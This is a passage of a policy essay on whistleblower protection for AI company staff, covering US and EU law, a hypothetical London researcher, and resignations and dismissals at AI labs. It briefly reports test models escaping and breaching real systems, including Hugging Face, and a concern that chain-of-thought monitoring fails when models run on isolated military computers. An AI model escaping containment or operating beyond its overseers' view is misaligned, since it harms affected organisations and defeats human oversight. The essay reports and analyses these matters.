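In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a worker would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and that the company could cite almost any response as a defence. The concern is serious, but they may overstate the burden. The bill also protects information about conduct that a worker "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. Protecting complaints about dangers that a company has neglected also makes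 some sense, although the company's lawyers could still argue over the phrase.

No agreement can waive the rights the bill gives workers, including an agreement to use private arbitration first. Gitau and colleagues object that this helps only people who already know their rights and are willing to risk a dispute. They propose banning any confidentiality or non-disparagement clause that staff could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports. They modelled the ban on the rule that OpenAI's critics used in their complaint to the American financial regulator. Under that amendment, an employer could break the law just by keeping a badly worded clause.

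They also propose protecting public statements when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Classified information would remain excluded. Federal government employees already have some protection for talking to the press, so their claim that protecting direct disclosure to the public would be unprecedented in American law is too strong. In *Department of Homeland Security v MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights. Extending similar protection to employees of private companies would still be a large step.

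### Where the American proposals stand

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. In June, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no action since the day Grassley introduced the bill and it was referred to a Senate committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman urging support for the bill, according to the Office of Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

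Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons tried another route in June 2026, proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the proposal a better chance. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, and a Senate committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is unclear whether the amendment has survived. If Congress does not pass the protections before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their supporters will have to introduce them again.

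The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In July members of the House introduced part of that draft as a separate bill, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It is unclear whether the separate bill kept any of the whistleblower protections.

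A House bill from October would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The Office of Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) confirms that the bill covers former workers. It could help someone who reported that an AI company had deceived its customers, but it was not designed for warnings about dangers that are still legal.

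The reported terms of the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Sundar Pichai signed for Google, add no protection for staff. The accord commits companies to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An engineer might tell the auditor about a danger, but nothing in the reported terms would stop the company from punishing her for it. The accord is also voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

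### A London researcher with a Californian parent company

Suppose a researcher works in London under an English contract with a British company owned by Google's parent in California. She finds that Google has released a model without the tests that its published safety framework requires, and her manager ignores her report.

SB 53 would almost certainly not protect her from retaliation. LawAI explains that California's whistleblowing law covers only employees whose contracts are under California law. She would also have to show that the frontier developer was her employer. Related companies' revenue counts towards whether a developer is large, but the law's employment rules do not extend to their staff. A researcher who moved to Google's Californian headquarters on a local contract would be in a much better position, but a few weeks there on a business trip would probably not be enough.

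She faces a similar problem with the federal bill, which does not mention workers abroad. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Carnero v Boston Scientific* (2006), a man who had worked for Latin American subsidiaries of an American company said he lost his job for reporting inflated sales figures. A federal appeals court held that the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud, did not cover him.

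To distinguish her case, the researcher might argue that her Alphabet shares make the American parent her employer too, because the bill defines an employer as anyone who pays "any compensation" to a person for work. She might add that managers in California decided to punish her. Neither argument would clearly overcome the presumption, and Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence about foreign subsidiaries.

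The EU's whistleblower directive does not protect a DeepMind employee in London, because Britain left the EU before the deadline for putting it into national law and never adopted it. She could probably still send a report through the AI Office's tool, since the European Commission describes it as open to people with a professional connection to an AI provider and mentions no residence requirement. But if Google dismissed her for it, a British tribunal would apply British law. If she worked for Google in Paris, she could rely on the French law that implements the directive.

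She could still cite these foreign laws in a British tribunal to show a breach of a legal obligation. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, and she could also write to the AI Office or a member of Congress. But none of them is a prescribed person in Britain, so she would normally have to meet the same conditions as for a disclosure to a newspaper, and show that going to a foreign authority was reasonable.

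She could also raise the missing tests with a colleague on the safety team in California. If SB 53 applies to Google and covers that colleague, he could report the evidence to the attorney general with legal protection that she lacks.

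## Should AI staff be free to warn the public?

DeepMind's staff are asking only for the freedom to criticise Google, but many arguments against public warnings are objections to leaking a company's secrets.

### Why the public might need insiders

Staff at an AI company see how a model behaves before its release, which tests were left unfinished for lack of time, and what managers said about the results. Outsiders mostly see what the company chooses to publish. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026) reports that one DeepMind employee told the Post that the public has a right to know about such a fast-changing technology. This is partly an argument about fairness, since people who bear a risk have some claim to hear about it, even if they can do little to reduce it.

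Companies sometimes disclose bad news themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each admitted that models under test had escaped and got into real computer systems without permission, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. But one of the victims was Hugging Face, which could have disclosed the breach itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies would have been as open about an incident that nobody else could detect.

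Britain has no AI regulator that could check on the public's behalf, and a company's internal channels usually end with managers who want to release the model. With so much money at stake, the companies also have strong reasons to sound reassuring. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation of almost $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

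Outsiders can check some of a company's promises. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 announcement that removed Google's bans on weapons and surveillance work, then told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner points this out in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, but anyone could have found the contradiction by comparing public statements. A promise to test every model thoroughly is much harder to check, because only people inside the company can see whether the testing was done.

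### Staff can be wrong

Spider's Web points out that criticising her employer does not make an employee impartial. She may lack context or have political views that affect how she reads the evidence.

An employee's mistaken warning can be difficult to correct. If she wrongly says that a model will help people make weapons, the company's best answer might be to describe the filter that prevents this. But that description would help people trying to get around the filter, so the company may have to either leave the false claim unanswered or make the model less safe.

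This is a serious problem, but a ban on criticism is a poor solution because it silences accurate critics as well as mistaken ones. Defamation law already gives companies a remedy for many false and damaging claims. Companies can also respond through their press offices, and colleagues who disagree can say so publicly. If the company is wrong, a ban may silence the people who could correct it.

Repeated warnings could also make the public stop listening. A senior Democrat in the US Congress, speaking anonymously, said that people who make extreme predictions about AI usually undermine their own credibility (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

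Vague warnings are probably the least useful to the public. Earlier in 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises. He wrote that the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, but gave no example. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter for not naming the danger, and Anthropic did not respond to the site's questions, so the public learned almost nothing it could check or act on.

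Confidentiality may partly explain why some warnings are vague. An employee who wants to stay well within her contract can voice a general worry but not describe the failed test that caused it. It's unclear whether this was true of Sharma, who may have had no particular incident in mind.

### Secrets and dangerous details

Google has good reason to impose a confidentiality clause, because rivals want to know how it trains Gemini and criminals want to know which questions get past its safeguards. But protecting these secrets doesn't justify a non-disparagement clause, since criticism that reveals a secret already breaches the duty of confidentiality. If an engineer complains that Google is rushing the tests of a model due in March, the confidentiality clause can protect the launch date without banning the complaint.

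The objection is much stronger against letting staff reveal confidential facts. A careful engineer could leave out the instructions a model gave for making a nerve agent, but naming the model might still tell a malicious person which one to try.

Computer security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for years. Google's own Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI company's staff could likewise report a danger privately and go public only if the company did not fix it in time. This works less well if people have already downloaded the model, because the company cannot fix their copies.

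### What fear of leaks does inside a company

A company that expects leaks may show test results to fewer people and put less in writing. Safety researchers would then know less about its models and might miss a danger. Critics could also be worse off if managers stopped inviting them to meetings.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, became public on 1 October 2026. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). All three deny wrongdoing. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

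OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their technical contact. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed the access for earlier work and could not get it removed. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

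Outsiders can't tell who is right without the details of the alleged breaches. If OpenAI is right, it enforced ordinary rules against people who kept breaking them. Even so, the three fired researchers warned in an open letter that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Punishing suspected leaks can therefore make staff share less, just as leaks can make managers share less. A company could reduce this fear by telling staff exactly what they may discuss with outsiders and giving written reasons when it dismisses someone.

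The case also suggests that deleting DeepMind's clause would free staff to criticize the company but give them little other protection. OpenAI had dropped its own standard ban on criticism in 2024, so the researchers could criticize it publicly within about a week of the news. OpenAI had to respond, and said that it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators. But dropping the ban did not protect the researchers' jobs, and it probably did little to reassure colleagues who feared being accused of mishandling information.

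### Turner and the Pentagon deal

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026, about six weeks after Google signed its contract with the Pentagon, and then published a long account of his attempt to stop the deal. Much of the public already knew about the contract, but Turner described something new, which was how Google had handled internal opposition to it.

Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page counterproposal. Relatively junior policy staff reviewed it, but he says their seniors never gave him an answer. He learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 one night, and says Google never announced it internally. He had also tried to persuade Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign. Dean and Hassabis had pledged in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. The final contract contained no binding limits, so Turner guesses that Dean never made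 the threat.

That guess shows the weakness of an insider's account. Turner did not see the final negotiations, and Dean might have made a threat that failed. Turner's account of his own messages and meetings is much stronger evidence.

Turner also raised a technical concern. Google's safety plans rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Turner expects the military to run Gemini on isolated computers, where Google cannot read the chain of thought, and he doubts that trained military staff will read it instead. He was partly guessing about the arrangement, but his warning is specific enough for an expert to check, and he could give it without revealing a secret.

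Turner disclosed private exchanges with executives, which Google may have considered confidential, but he didn't publish the contract, and he withheld the details of his lunch with Dean and the full text of an internal petition. He appears to have worked in California, so he may never have signed the lifetime ban found in London contracts. His freedom to publish is therefore weak evidence that a London colleague could safely do the same.

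Google does not appear to have changed the deal in response. Dean left the company in August, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon contract was the reason.

An earlier public statement may have had more effect. In March, Dean, Turner and other Google employees signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. According to a *New York Times* report that Turner cites, their signatures made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google. The employees signed while still at Google, before it had made its decision. By contrast, Google's change to new London contracts frees people to criticise only after they leave, when it may be too late to influence the decision they object to.

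### Coxon's warning about extinction

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026, after four months at the company and an earlier job at OpenAI. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he gave up his equity to leave. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his claims were right.

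Coxon's warning was mostly a judgement about the future, and the idea that AI could cause human extinction was not new. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%.

The public learned more from the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for getting a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that the company's more senior employees were more concerned. That is his impression and not a survey result, but outsiders could not easily have learned it from the company's official statements.

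Press accounts do not suggest that any of the three revealed a trade secret. But Coxon's attack on his employer would almost certainly have breached an older DeepMind contract, even after he had resigned. Hubinger and Marks would have taken a greater risk, because they still worked there. UK whistleblowing law would probably not have protected most of what Coxon said, since it was largely opinion and prediction.

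Dozens of members of Congress quickly called for urgent action. Their proposals ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the debate behind one bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that New York City's council speaker invited Coxon to testify in October while the council considered its own AI bills.

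However, Solender found little urgency among the Republican leaders of the House, which had only four working days left before the November election. Hallas (2026) reports in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that President Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. Congress does not appear to have passed an AI safety law since.

The companies did more. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's first post, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. It is hard to know how much credit Coxon deserves, because the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people, and in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow AI development. But Coxon probably made it harder for the companies to put off acting.

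### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without taking enough care.

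Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he argued this method guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

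OpenAI could reasonably answer that releasing systems gradually reveals problems that laboratory tests miss. Robinson's argument is strongest for irreversible failures, since a company can learn little from a mistake that causes a catastrophe.

Robinson's job made his argument more informative than the same argument from an outsider. Someone who had read only OpenAI's safety reports would not have known that the person in charge of writing them thought the company's culture was broken. Press accounts do not mention any confidential material in his essay. OpenAI said it continues to strengthen its safety practices, but it does not appear to have announced a specific change in response. No government action has been linked to the essay.

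### Compromises between silence and full disclosure

Google could give staff more freedom without letting them publish whatever they liked. The main options would allow very different kinds of warning.

| Design | What staff could do | What they still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports to an outside body | Hand over confidential evidence of a danger | Warn the public themselves |
| Publication after a deadline | Reveal a danger that the company has failed to fix in, say, 90 days | Publish at once, or give details that would help an attacker |
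| A ban that ends a year after they leave | Criticise the company on any subject after that year | Criticise it before then |
| An exception for concerns about risk | Criticise the company's approach to risk at any time | Reveal secrets, or criticise the company on other subjects |
| Outside evaluators with access to the company | Answer the evaluators' questions and show them agreed records | Publish the same records themselves |

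Anonymous reporting would suit an engineer with evidence of a dangerous model, if the outside body had the expertise to understand the evidence and the power to act on it. It would have been of little use to Robinson, because readers took his criticism seriously knowing what his job had been. They would have taken an anonymous complaint that OpenAI was rushing much less seriously.

A deadline would press the company to fix a problem and give it a fair chance to explain why the engineer was mistaken. Someone independent would need the power to shorten the deadline if people were already in danger. The engineer would also need a way to challenge the company if it wrongly claimed to have fixed the problem.

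A one-year ban would be clearly better than a lifetime ban, but it suits AI badly. Under such a ban, Coxon could not have published his warning until September 2027. By then, the companies would probably be several generations past the models he knew. A short delay can give a company time to fix a dangerous flaw, but there is no similar reason to delay an opinion.

An exception for warnings about risk would come closest to what DeepMind's staff want, but it would be hard to decide what counts as a risk. Google might accept that a warning about losing control of AI qualifies but deny that an objection to a military contract does, so the exception might not cover Turner's main complaint. A narrow exception would leave staff unsure what they could say, and that uncertainty is a large part of what deters them now. A broad one could cover any harm to people outside the company, including harm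 from lawful uses, which would leave Google with little more than a ban on complaints about pay, managers and the quality of its products. It would be simpler to delete the whole ban for people who have left.

The broad exception makes more sense for current employees, who still owe Google some loyalty. It could require them to make clear that they are not speaking for the company, as Marks did when he replied to Coxon.

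Outside evaluators can examine secrets that staff should not publish. METR and Redwood showed the public the scale of the Hugging Face attack in their report, although they called their investigation brief and could see the records only because OpenAI let them. Turner wants independent auditors and review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, with legislation to follow. His proposal to Google included a review body that would advise on contracts in private. If executives overruled it, the company's AI staff would learn of this from a yearly report, but the public would still have depended on one of those employees being free to speak.

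Evaluators also need staff who can talk to them without fear. Whatever OpenAI's real reason for dismissing Korbak, an engineer in a similar job will want to know which records she may share and who can approve an exception. Google could put both in writing before inviting evaluators in.
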